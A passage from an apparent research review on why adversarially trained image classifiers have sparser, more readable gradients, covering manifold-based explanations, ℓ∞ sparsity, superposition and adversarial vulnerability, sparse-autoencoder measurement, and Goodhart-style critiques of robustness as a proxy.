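Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values look like static. Researchers often assume that natural pictures lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A small step along this surface turns one plausible picture into another, for instance by changing the lighting or tilting a head, while a small step away from it adds something that no natural picture contains.

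Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, used this idea to explain readable gradients. To measure how far an attacked picture was from the manifold, they passed it through a generative network that reproduces natural-looking pictures and checked how much it changed. Attacks on robust networks stayed closer to the manifold than attacks on ordinary ones, and larger perturbation budgets in training brought them closer still. They conjectured that ordinary training tilts the decision boundary towards directions in which pictures hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. They checked this on a two-dimensional toy dataset but left the theory for later work.

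Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, supplied some of that theory. They add random noise u to a picture and split it into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, u_off. A model is off-manifold robust if the perpendicular part accounts for only a small share of the resulting change in its output. Their first theorem equates this share, for very weak noise, with the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold:

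$$\lim_{\sigma\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;=\;\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

In the proof, a small step u changes the output by about ∇f·u. Squaring this change and averaging over noise of equal strength σ in every direction gives σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise is restricted to directions off the manifold, the same calculation gives σ²‖∇_off f‖². Dividing the second result by the first cancels σ². If the ratio is near zero, the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold, so following it changes the picture in ways that natural pictures vary.

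This is close to restating what a gradient is. The harder problem is why robust training should reduce sensitivity mainly off the manifold, when it penalises sensitivity in every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues' main argument uses a penalty on the squared gradient, which splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2=\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}}f\|^2+\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2$$

To tell cats from dogs, a network has to change its output somewhere along the manifold between them, so reducing the on-manifold part of the gradient eventually lowers accuracy. The training pictures all lie on the manifold, so reducing the off-manifold part does not lower accuracy on them. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first. The paper acknowledges that it does not prove this rigorously.

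#### Signal and distractor

A gradient that lies along the manifold could still highlight the sky behind a bird, since skies vary naturally too. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each picture into a signal (the pixels that carry information about the label) and a distractor (the pixels statistically independent of the label). If birds and other animals appear against the same mix of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

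Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible for someone who knows exactly how likely every picture is in every class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

The distractor looks the same in every class, so it contributes equally to each ∇log p(x|j). Because the probabilities p(j|x) add up to 1, the sum subtracts exactly what the distractor contributed to the first term, leaving only the signal. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie on this signal manifold.

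#### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, to estimate 128 directions along the manifold at each picture. A random gradient would have about 96% of its squared length outside those directions. They then added noise along the manifold or away from it and measured how much the networks' outputs changed.

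To measure how natural a gradient looked, they used LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual similarity, to compare it with the score from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The score is the direction in which a picture would become more probable, and it stood in for the unknown gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

The three training methods gave the same pattern. In the first regime, weak robustness, the networks are accurate but react more to noise off the manifold than along it, and their gradients look like static. As training puts more weight on robustness, off-manifold sensitivity falls while on-manifold sensitivity stays roughly constant. Once off-manifold sensitivity is the lower of the two, the networks enter the Bayes-aligned regime, where they are still accurate and their gradients resemble the score most closely. Putting even more weight on robustness leads to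 the third regime, excessive robustness, where on-manifold sensitivity also falls, accuracy drops steeply and the gradients lose their resemblance to the score. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy and resemblance also declined when training was too strong.

So readability rises and then falls as robustness increases. If each increase in robustness removed more meaningless features, readability would be expected to keep rising. The pattern fits Aggarwal and colleagues' digit experiment, in which small perturbation budgets helped most. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that benchmarks should distinguish the two kinds of robustness, because a model that is more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier is insensitive to differences that matter.

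The evidence on what people would see is less direct. No people judged the gradients, and LPIPS relies on the internal activity of an ordinary image network. The diffusion score also covers everything in a natural picture, including the background, so resemblance to it can't show that a gradient is concentrated on the signal. To test that, Srinivas and colleagues placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was proportionally much larger in a robust network. This supports their hypothesis, but only in a case where they had made the distractor irrelevant by design.

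The off-manifold explanation is still in use. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, cites it as a reason for using robust networks to decide which changes to a picture count as natural.

### Why ℓ∞ attacks produce sparse maps

The saliency maps of many robust networks are sparse, with a few bright pixels and large areas close to zero. Neither the alignment argument nor the manifold argument explains this sparsity. The explanation depends on the norm that limits the attacker's perturbations.

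Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out the case of a linear classifier with weights w and a loss of the form g(−y⟨w, x⟩), where g increases as the answer gets worse. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every pixel by ε, and does the most damage by moving each one against the sign of its weight. The loss becomes

$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\langle w,x\rangle\big),\qquad \|w\|_1=|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots$$

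The attack thus has the same effect as an ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and is often used to push unimportant weights towards zero. Chalasani and colleagues show that each training step tends to shrink the weights of features whose average association with the label is weaker than ε.

Training against ℓ∞ attacks can strongly favour sparse gradients. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a gradient with an ℓ2 length of 1 could be concentrated on a single colour value or spread evenly over all 3,072. With the usual budget of 8/255, an ℓ∞ attacker can change the score by about 0.03 in the first case and 1.74 in the second. An ℓ2 attacker can change it by the same amount in both cases, so training against ℓ2 attacks gives no such reason to concentrate the gradient.

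Lunk and colleagues extended the argument beyond linear classifiers. They start from the fact that, for certain loss functions, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training plus ε times a total-variation term. This term measures how far an attacker can push the output towards the wrong class within the budget, averaged over the data and divided by ε. As the budget shrinks, it approaches the average size of the gradient:

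$$\mathrm{TV}(f)=\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_{*}\,d\mu(x)$$

Here μ is the distribution of the data, and the starred norm is the dual of the attacker's norm. The dual norm measures how much damage the attacker can do per unit of budget. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For a linear classifier the gradient is w everywhere, so under an ℓ∞ attack the term reduces to the ℓ1 penalty on the weights.

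Their theorem covers two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. As the amount of data and the number of units grow without limit, and the attack budget and the usual penalty on large weights shrink to zero at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable error. If several classifiers achieve that error, they approach one that minimises the total variation plus a measure of complexity.

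A toy dataset illustrates this. It contains a square region where the labels are random, so no decision boundary inside it is better than another. Ordinary training drew a wildly oscillating boundary through the square. Training against ℓ∞ attacks drew a simple one made largely of horizontal and vertical stretches, where the gradient depends on only one coordinate. Training against ℓ2 attacks also drew a simple boundary, but a roughly diagonal one. Since the data favored none of these boundaries, their shapes, and the tidy gradients that adversarial training produced, came from the training method.

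The proof does not fully match practice, because real image networks are much deeper and have fixed budgets, and with the standard loss function the total-variation objective is only similar to adversarial training. Lunk and colleagues therefore also measured sparsity directly, using Hoyer sparsity, which runs from 0, when all entries of the gradient are equally large, to 1, when only one is nonzero. Two-layer networks that separated frogs from ships scored about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation term. In deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ budget but, as the theory predicts, did not rise with ℓ2 attacks. Few gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were extremely close to it.

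Other measurements give similar results. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured saliency maps with the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels dominate the map. Adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on small pictures of clothing. On ten ImageNet classes it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, but the perturbations used in training there were limited to 1/255, compared with 0.1 (about 25/255) on the other two datasets.

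Sparsity is different from readability. The gradients were readable for the MIT group's ImageNet animals and Kaur and colleagues' smoothed network, even though both involved ℓ2 rather than ℓ∞ robustness. A map with a few bright pixels scattered at random would be sparse but meaningless. Lunk and colleagues' theory explains why ℓ∞ training produces such clean maps, but not why the remaining bright pixels follow the object.

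One of their pictures is a reason for caution about reading these maps as evidence for a class. They computed gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The ordinary network's maps looked like noise, but the robust networks' maps were sparse and structured even for these wrong classes. A single photograph proves little, but this result is what one would expect if robust training makes gradients tidier in general.

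### Signal in the data and meaning to people

Srinivas and colleagues' explanation is the closest of these to the MIT group's. Both imply that robust networks stop responding to patterns that are nearly absent from natural images, and both allow for a real change in what the network has learned. They differ from the most sceptical reading, which is that the gradient would look tidy whatever the network had learned. Aggarwal and colleagues' digit experiment also makes that reading hard to accept as a full account.

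But even the more favourable explanation defines the signal statistically. If most cows in a training set stand on grass and most camels stand on sand, the ground carries information about the label and so belongs to the signal. The gradient of the best possible classifier for that data would highlight the grass as well as the cow. The gradient map could be sharp, recognisable and exactly on the signal manifold, yet still include grass, which is not part of what people mean by "cow".

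Srinivas and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the background is independent of the label. They also point out that the assumption can fail when a dataset has many varied classes, because the background may then indicate the class, leaving no distractor to ignore. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, may well be such a dataset. In that case, a gradient confined to the signal shows what distinguishes the classes in the training pictures, which may not be what people mean by the class names.

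## The view that overlapping features cause both problems

The MIT group and the gradient theorists both ask which patterns in a picture a network responds to. Another explanation, from research on the insides of neural networks, concerns how a network stores those patterns. If it packs many features into a limited number of dimensions, the features overlap. The overlap could both make the network's internal activity hard to read and let an attacker set off one feature by slightly disturbing many others.

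### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity, which has one dimension for each neuron. The layer's activity on an input is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activity points in that feature's direction.

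Only n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions. Superposition means storing more than n features as directions in that space, so some of them overlap, and reading one feature also picks up part of those that overlap with it. Researchers call this interference.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. When a network had two dimensions for five features, and most features were present most of the time, it kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When the features were rare enough, it stored all five as directions spread around a circle. If the spacing is even, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and a feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's reading and subtracts 0.81 from each of the other two. Subtracting a constant removes the 0.31, and a ReLU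 unit turns negative readings into zero. This works as long as neighbouring features seldom occur together. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller and the number of extra features far larger.

In such a network, some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The connections between layers are also confusing, because some link features that merely happen to overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections a central issue in moving from explaining one answer to understanding a model more broadly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a neuron can also respond to several features without superposition, if the features' directions are all at right angles but don't line up with the neurons.

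### How small overlaps add up to an attack

If every feature direction has length 1, the reading for a target feature t is

$$\text{reading}_t \;=\; a_t+\sum_{i\neq t} a_i\,\langle v_t,v_i\rangle$$

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the inner product ⟨vₜ, vᵢ⟩ measures how much it overlaps the target.

Suppose the target feature overlaps 400 others, each with an inner product of 0.1. An ordinary input might contain three of them at strength 1, which adds 0.3 to the target's reading. The network can cancel this by always subtracting 0.3. An attacker activates all 400 by 0.025 each. This change has size √(400 × 0.025²) = 0.5, but it raises the reading by 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1.0. A change of the same size aimed at the target alone would raise it by only 0.5. After the network subtracts 0.3, the reading is still 0.7, although the input contains none of the target feature.

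Many small changes add up here, as in the MIT group's example of ten thousand weak clues, but those clues all predicted the label, whereas the 400 features here may have nothing to do with the target. The attack would then succeed only because of where the network stored them. That would explain why perturbations look like noise to people, since they would contain faint traces of hundreds of unrelated features. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the finding that networks can learn to classify real pictures from perturbed, mislabelled ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that the perturbations contain interfering mixtures of useful features, but does not test this.

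The example also simplifies the attacker's task by letting them change features directly. Someone attacking an image classifier can only change pixels, and the limit on pixel changes restricts which features they can move and by how much.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on their small networks, with attacks a tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition emerged, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They noted that an extreme version of the idea could also explain why robust networks are less accurate (they must store fewer features) and perhaps why they are more interpretable. They hesitated to apply this to real networks because adversarial examples have other compelling explanations. Adversarial training reduced superposition in their networks, but removed it completely only when the attacks were 80% of the size of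 the input, far too large to be imperceptible.

### Interventions in small networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested both directions of cause and effect in a network of the same kind, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks and changed how often each feature appeared in the training data, from every input to a tenth of them. The networks trained on rarer features stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable. With attacks designed like Elhage and colleagues', the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

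Making features rarer changes the data as well as how the network stores them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should work against their result, because rarer features leave fewer active units for an attack to pass through. Their reverse experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on equally rare features, with and without attacked inputs in the training data. Training on attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

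Two findings suggest that vulnerability depends on more than the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped when the networks' features formed opposite pairs, perhaps because each feature then pushes its partner's reading below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero. The robust networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable than others.

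Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show how the arrangement determines the attack. Their small networks receive several pieces of evidence for each class and have to name the class with the largest total. A narrow layer forces the classes to share dimensions. For a network with an encoder W that leads into the narrow layer and a direction w for each class, they prove that the most damaging ℓ2 perturbation satisfies

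$$\delta\;\propto\;W^{\top}\big(w_{\text{target}}-w_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps the difference between the target and the source, including classes that seem irrelevant. PGD, which doesn't use the formula, found almost the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity to the predicted ones was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random directions.

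When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Networks with narrower layers were vulnerable. Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions, so the number of classes can't explain the difference.

The same theory offers another explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the pieces of evidence were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The transfer rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Two networks could therefore share a weakness because they learned similar overlaps, even if the perturbation contains no pattern that predicts the label.

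Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that both problems have a single cause, and their experiments don't measure whether people can understand the networks.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a layer's activity as a few active entries from a long list, on each version's internal activity. If a network stores more features with more overlap, an SAE restricted to a few entries should reconstruct its activity less well. Whether limited to 8, 16 or 32 active entries, the SAEs reconstructed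 the activity of the more robust networks better.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would make reconstruction easier. But robust training might confine the activity to fewer dimensions, which would leave an SAE with less to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Shi and colleagues also object that the test leaves such alternatives unexamined.

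Another measurement is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. In the last stage of ResNet-18, ordinary pictures activated 126 SAE entries on average, pictures altered by PGD activated 351, and pictures altered by a weaker, one-step attack activated only 128. The increase under PGD is expected if attacks work by disturbing many features at once. But an SAE fitted to ordinary pictures might weakly activate many entries in response to any sufficiently unusual activity.

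These experiments test only whether robustness affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so they could not say how much of the network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks comes from overlapping features.

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to that experiment by adding a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, another common type of image network. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and varied the layer's width from two to ten dimensions. Each class has a known direction in this layer, so its overlaps with the other classes can be computed exactly. The table shows how closely those overlaps predicted an attack's effects on classes other than its source and target, along with the networks' accuracy.

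| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked (2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In the narrowest layers, the overlaps predict the side effects of an attack very well. A perturbation that changed the classifier's label from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the class directions. So attacks on real image classifiers can exploit interference.

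The last column fits the theory poorly, because reducing the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 hardly changed accuracy under attack. As a share of each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, accuracy under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%. Accuracy under ordinary blur and noise did rise with the width of the layer, so Stevinson and colleagues take the flat column as evidence that vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity. But if overlap in this layer were the main weakness, removing most of it should have helped. The attacks may exploit overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, or some weakness unrelated to superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability but leave open how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

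### Which features adversarial training removes

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network abandon its non-robust features, which an attacker can easily change. The network then has fewer features to store, so it needs less overlap between them.

Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's design, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but fixed in advance which features were fragile. Elimadi multiplied the values of thirty "robust" features by 6 and those of seventy "non-robust" features by 0.2. At all four levels of feature rarity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the seventy non-robust features. The ordinary network dropped none at the two levels where features were rarest.

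The match is exact, but the design makes it likely. The attack budget was roughly 1, a tenth of the size of an average input. Fragile features could not exceed 0.2, so an attacker could make a change several times larger than the feature itself, whereas strong features were usually above 4.5 when present. Giving up the fragile features also raised the loss only a little, because the loss is the squared error in rebuilding the inputs, and an error in a feature thirty times smaller counts 900 times less. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means faint, whereas the MIT group used it to mean predictive but fragile. Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up is an approximation.

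The experiment is still useful because it suggests how the MIT account and the superposition account could fit together. If the network becomes robust by dropping fragile features, the reduced overlap may be a result of robustness and contribute little to it. Robust networks could then be harder to fool and easier to read because they store fewer fragile features, even if attacks never worked mainly through overlap.

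### Robust networks that gain features

The strongest evidence against a single cause comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They too use SAEs, but measure how evenly the activity is spread over the entries, not how well the SAE reconstructs it. If entry i accounts for a share pᵢ of all the SAE's activity across many pictures, the number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

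$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons in the layer and count a ratio above 1 as superposition. In small networks where they could check the true amount of superposition, the ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

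They then trained networks of several kinds and sizes against PGD attacks. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce the number of effective features. Instead, the direction of the change depended on how hard the task was for the network:

- On pictures of digits and clothing, networks that distinguished two classes gained features, up to twice the original number. With ten classes they tended to lose features, in some cases up to 60%.
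- Single-layer networks with eight units lost features on every digit task. Those with 512 units gained them, even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers grew up to fourfold. At a quarter of the usual width, the late growth disappeared.

Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the scarcity regime, the network has no spare capacity because the task is hard or the network is small, and adversarial training removes features. In the abundance regime, the network has spare capacity, and adversarial training adds features that help it resist attack. Some of their results fit neither regime well. Moderate adversarial training sometimes raised the number of features and stronger training then lowered it, and they could not explain why.

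If a network can become more robust while storing more features, then a reduction in features can't be the general explanation for why networks become robust or why robust networks look more interpretable. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may replace shortcuts with richer, more human-like features, much as the MIT group proposed, or that networks may become more interpretable only in the scarcity regime.

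### Replies on behalf of a single cause

A defender of the superposition account can answer that more features do not always mean more overlap. By Bereska and colleagues' definition, a layer with 500 neurons can go from 100 effective features to 400 without interference. An increase in features may therefore be harmless in a wide network trained on an easy task. This reply works only where the number of effective features stays below the number of neurons.

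Another answer is that the arrangement of the features matters more than their number. Stevinson and colleagues give an example of two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions. An attack that turns class 1 into class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged in one network and strongly changes it in the other. Adversarial training might add features while separating the pairs whose overlap an attacker could exploit. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If superposition may rise or fall as a network becomes robust, researchers need to measure the harmful overlaps specifically, and so far they can do this only where they know the feature directions.

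The two ResNet-18 results may also be compatible. Gorton and Lewis's networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, which may put them in the scarcity regime, while Bereska and colleagues' had only the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The two studies also used different measures. Good reconstruction from a few active entries shows that a few features are enough to describe each picture, while a high F shows that many features are in use across the whole collection. A network that used a few features per picture, drawn from a very large stock, would have both good reconstruction and a high F. Better reconstruction would then not show that the network stores fewer features, although Gorton and Lewis's test assumes that it does.

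### Can sparse autoencoders measure superposition?

Both results depend on SAEs finding something close to the features the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four SAE types tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, though they reconstructed the activity fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance. The fourth type, TopK, which fixes the number of active entries, recovered 43%. Gorton and Lewis's comparison at 8, 16 and 32 entries used TopK, so this criticism weakens their result less than it might have. Still, the test shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

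Korznikov and colleagues also used the activity of language models to compare normal SAEs with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that SAEs trained identically except for their random starting point share only about 30% of their features.

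*SAEBench* (2025) found that, on most of its supervised tests, SAEs trained on a real language model clearly outperformed those trained on a model with random weights, so SAEs do pick up something that the model has learned. Bereska and colleagues advise using their measure only to compare networks under identical settings, not to count features. Such a comparison can still be valid if SAE errors affect both networks equally. But adversarial training changes the activity that the SAE has to describe, so it might also change how many features the SAE misses or splits in two.

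Less superposition may also not make a network easier to explain. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used adversarial training to show that simpler internal features need not come with smaller circuits, the parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task.

Bereska and colleagues propose testing the link with robustness more directly, by designing a network to limit superposition and then measuring how well it resists attack. Stevinson and colleagues' experiment with vision transformers is a partial version of this test. Widening the final layer removed most of the measured overlap but almost none of the vulnerability.

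## The view that robustness is a proxy that can miss meaning

The explanations so far differ on why robust networks look easier to understand. Sceptics question how much robust accuracy reveals about what a network has learned. They agree that a network does not process a picture as a person does if an invisible change to the picture changes its answer. But researchers now train networks specifically to withstand such changes, and a network might do so while remaining unlike a person in most other respects.

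### How a symptom became a target

Early research on adversarial perturbations had no security motive. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues' discovery that tiny changes could fool an image classifier was striking because it showed the limits of comparing neural networks with human perception. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then proposed measuring the problem by counting the errors a network makes within a norm budget. This avoided the need for people to label every possible picture, because a picture close enough to a labelled one can safely be given the same label. They meant the norm budget as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solutions would also solve harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions turned out to optimise the score directly and do not seem to generalise to other kinds of attack.

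The sceptical argument is that robustness became weaker evidence about what networks learn once researchers began training for it. When researchers trained networks only for accuracy, failure under small perturbations was a symptom of something general about how the networks processed pictures. Adversarial training removes the symptom but may not remove the cause, so robustness after such training is only weak evidence that the cause is gone.

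*Review and Outlook* (2026), a blog essay by a robustness researcher, argues that Goodhart's law applies twice. Ordinary training optimises accuracy, so networks learn shortcuts that an attacker can exploit. Adversarial training then optimises robustness, which treats a symptom as the ultimate goal. The essay calls adversarial training the only effective defence of the past decade, but says it "brings barely any insights" into larger perturbations, other types of change or unfamiliar data. It reports no experiments, and this last claim is too strong, because in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, weak adversarial training on house numbers also improved accuracy on handwritten digits.

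Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over to changes outside the training limit. They used Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its limit of 0.3 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). Their attack could change the background by any amount but could not change pixels in or near the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. Training with a larger limit would not help much, because a limit large enough to include these changes would also include pictures of other digits.

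They also questioned why the changes should be imperceptible, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They looked for a real product or system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could detect, and found no compelling case.

Much of this argument is about security, and only part of it applies to explainability. A perturbation that no real attacker would bother with can still reveal how a network works. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini says that making a classifier label a cat as guacamole is not a real threat, but points to something fundamental about machine-learning models. The result on MNIST backgrounds does apply to explainability, because a network that recognized digits as people do would ignore marks in the margin, and this one had learned to resist only a particular set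 of changes.

### Which Goodhart effects fit

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, adversarial, causal and extremal. They do not apply these to adversarial examples, so the mapping that follows is this report's interpretation. The goal is a network that responds to what people respond to, and the proxy is robust accuracy.

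A regressional effect arises because any imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how much this matters depends on how often the error is extreme. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades only slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are common enough, the correlation can turn negative. They estimate that selecting more strictly than the top 49% can then be counterproductive, even when proxy and goal have an overall correlation of 0.9. But Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe a benign case in which the correlation disappears among the top scorers while the goal keeps improving. It is hard to say which case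 applies to robust accuracy without knowing how its error is distributed.

An adversarial effect occurs when another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. The attacker in adversarial training does not fit this description, because the attack is part of the measurement. Researchers who gain from publishing high scores fit it better. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work found to be less robust than first reported. Weak testing inflates robust accuracy, but it does not affect what a truly robust network has learned.

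The causal kind seems more relevant. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores are correlated. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on both may rise, but the remaining differences between pupils come from other things, so a high score on one test is weaker evidence of a high score on the other. Robustness and readability may also share a cause. A network that relies on large, visible shapes should be both harder to fool and easier to understand. If adversarial training increases this reliance, as the MIT group believes, both will improve. The remaining differences in robust accuracy between robust networks could still come mainly from their size or the amount of synthetic training data. Robustness would then help predict readability when comparing an ordinary network with a robust one, but might not when comparing the tenth and first networks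 on a leaderboard. If training raises robustness without the shared cause, readability need not improve at all.

An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limit. For robustness, the limit is the budget at which a perturbation can change what a picture shows. Beyond that budget, a network that keeps its answer may no longer match human judgement, as it does for smaller perturbations. Srinivas and colleagues' regime of excessive robustness, where accuracy and the resemblance of gradients to natural variation both fall, looks like an example.

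### A robust classifier that uses the background

The worked example behind the MIT account shows how robustness could rise without the shared cause. A classifier that uses only its strong coordinate is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, whatever the coordinate depicts. Suppose the labels are "cow" and "camel", and the coordinate is the colour of the ground, with +1 for grass and −1 for sand. An attacker who can shift it by 0.06 cannot turn grass into sand, so robust accuracy is still 95%. If the link is then reversed, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the same classifier is right 5% of the time.

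The problem remains if the animal's shape is added as a second strong coordinate. If shape also matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the ground, a classifier that uses shape and one that uses the ground have identical robust accuracy. A classifier that uses both does no better, because when the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the ground instead matches the label 97% of the time, the most accurate rule is to always follow the ground, and training for robust accuracy will favour this rule. Its accuracy then falls to 3% when the link between ground and label is reversed, while a classifier that uses shape stays at 95%.

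The background classifier is easy to understand. Anyone who knows which number it uses can predict all its answers, and its gradient highlights the ground. But it does not detect what people mean by a cow. The example therefore shows that a classifier can be robust without responding as people do. It leaves open whether a robust network could be unexplainable in every sense of the word. We can learn how much real robust networks rely on backgrounds only by measuring it.

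### Ignoring changes that people see

The background classifier also has the opposite fault to the one adversarial training corrects. Its answer does not change if someone replaces the cow with a camel and leaves the grass. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this fault excessive invariance and look for it in ordinary networks.

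They built an ImageNet classifier from reversible steps, which keep all the information in a picture. Its last layer contains 1,000 class scores and a much longer list of numbers that don't affect the answer. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a picture. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The reversible design does not explain this result. The classifier was about as accurate as standard networks of the time, and a gradient-based search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, a conventional network. Such pictures are closely related to model metamers, which produce the same activity inside a network as a natural picture does.

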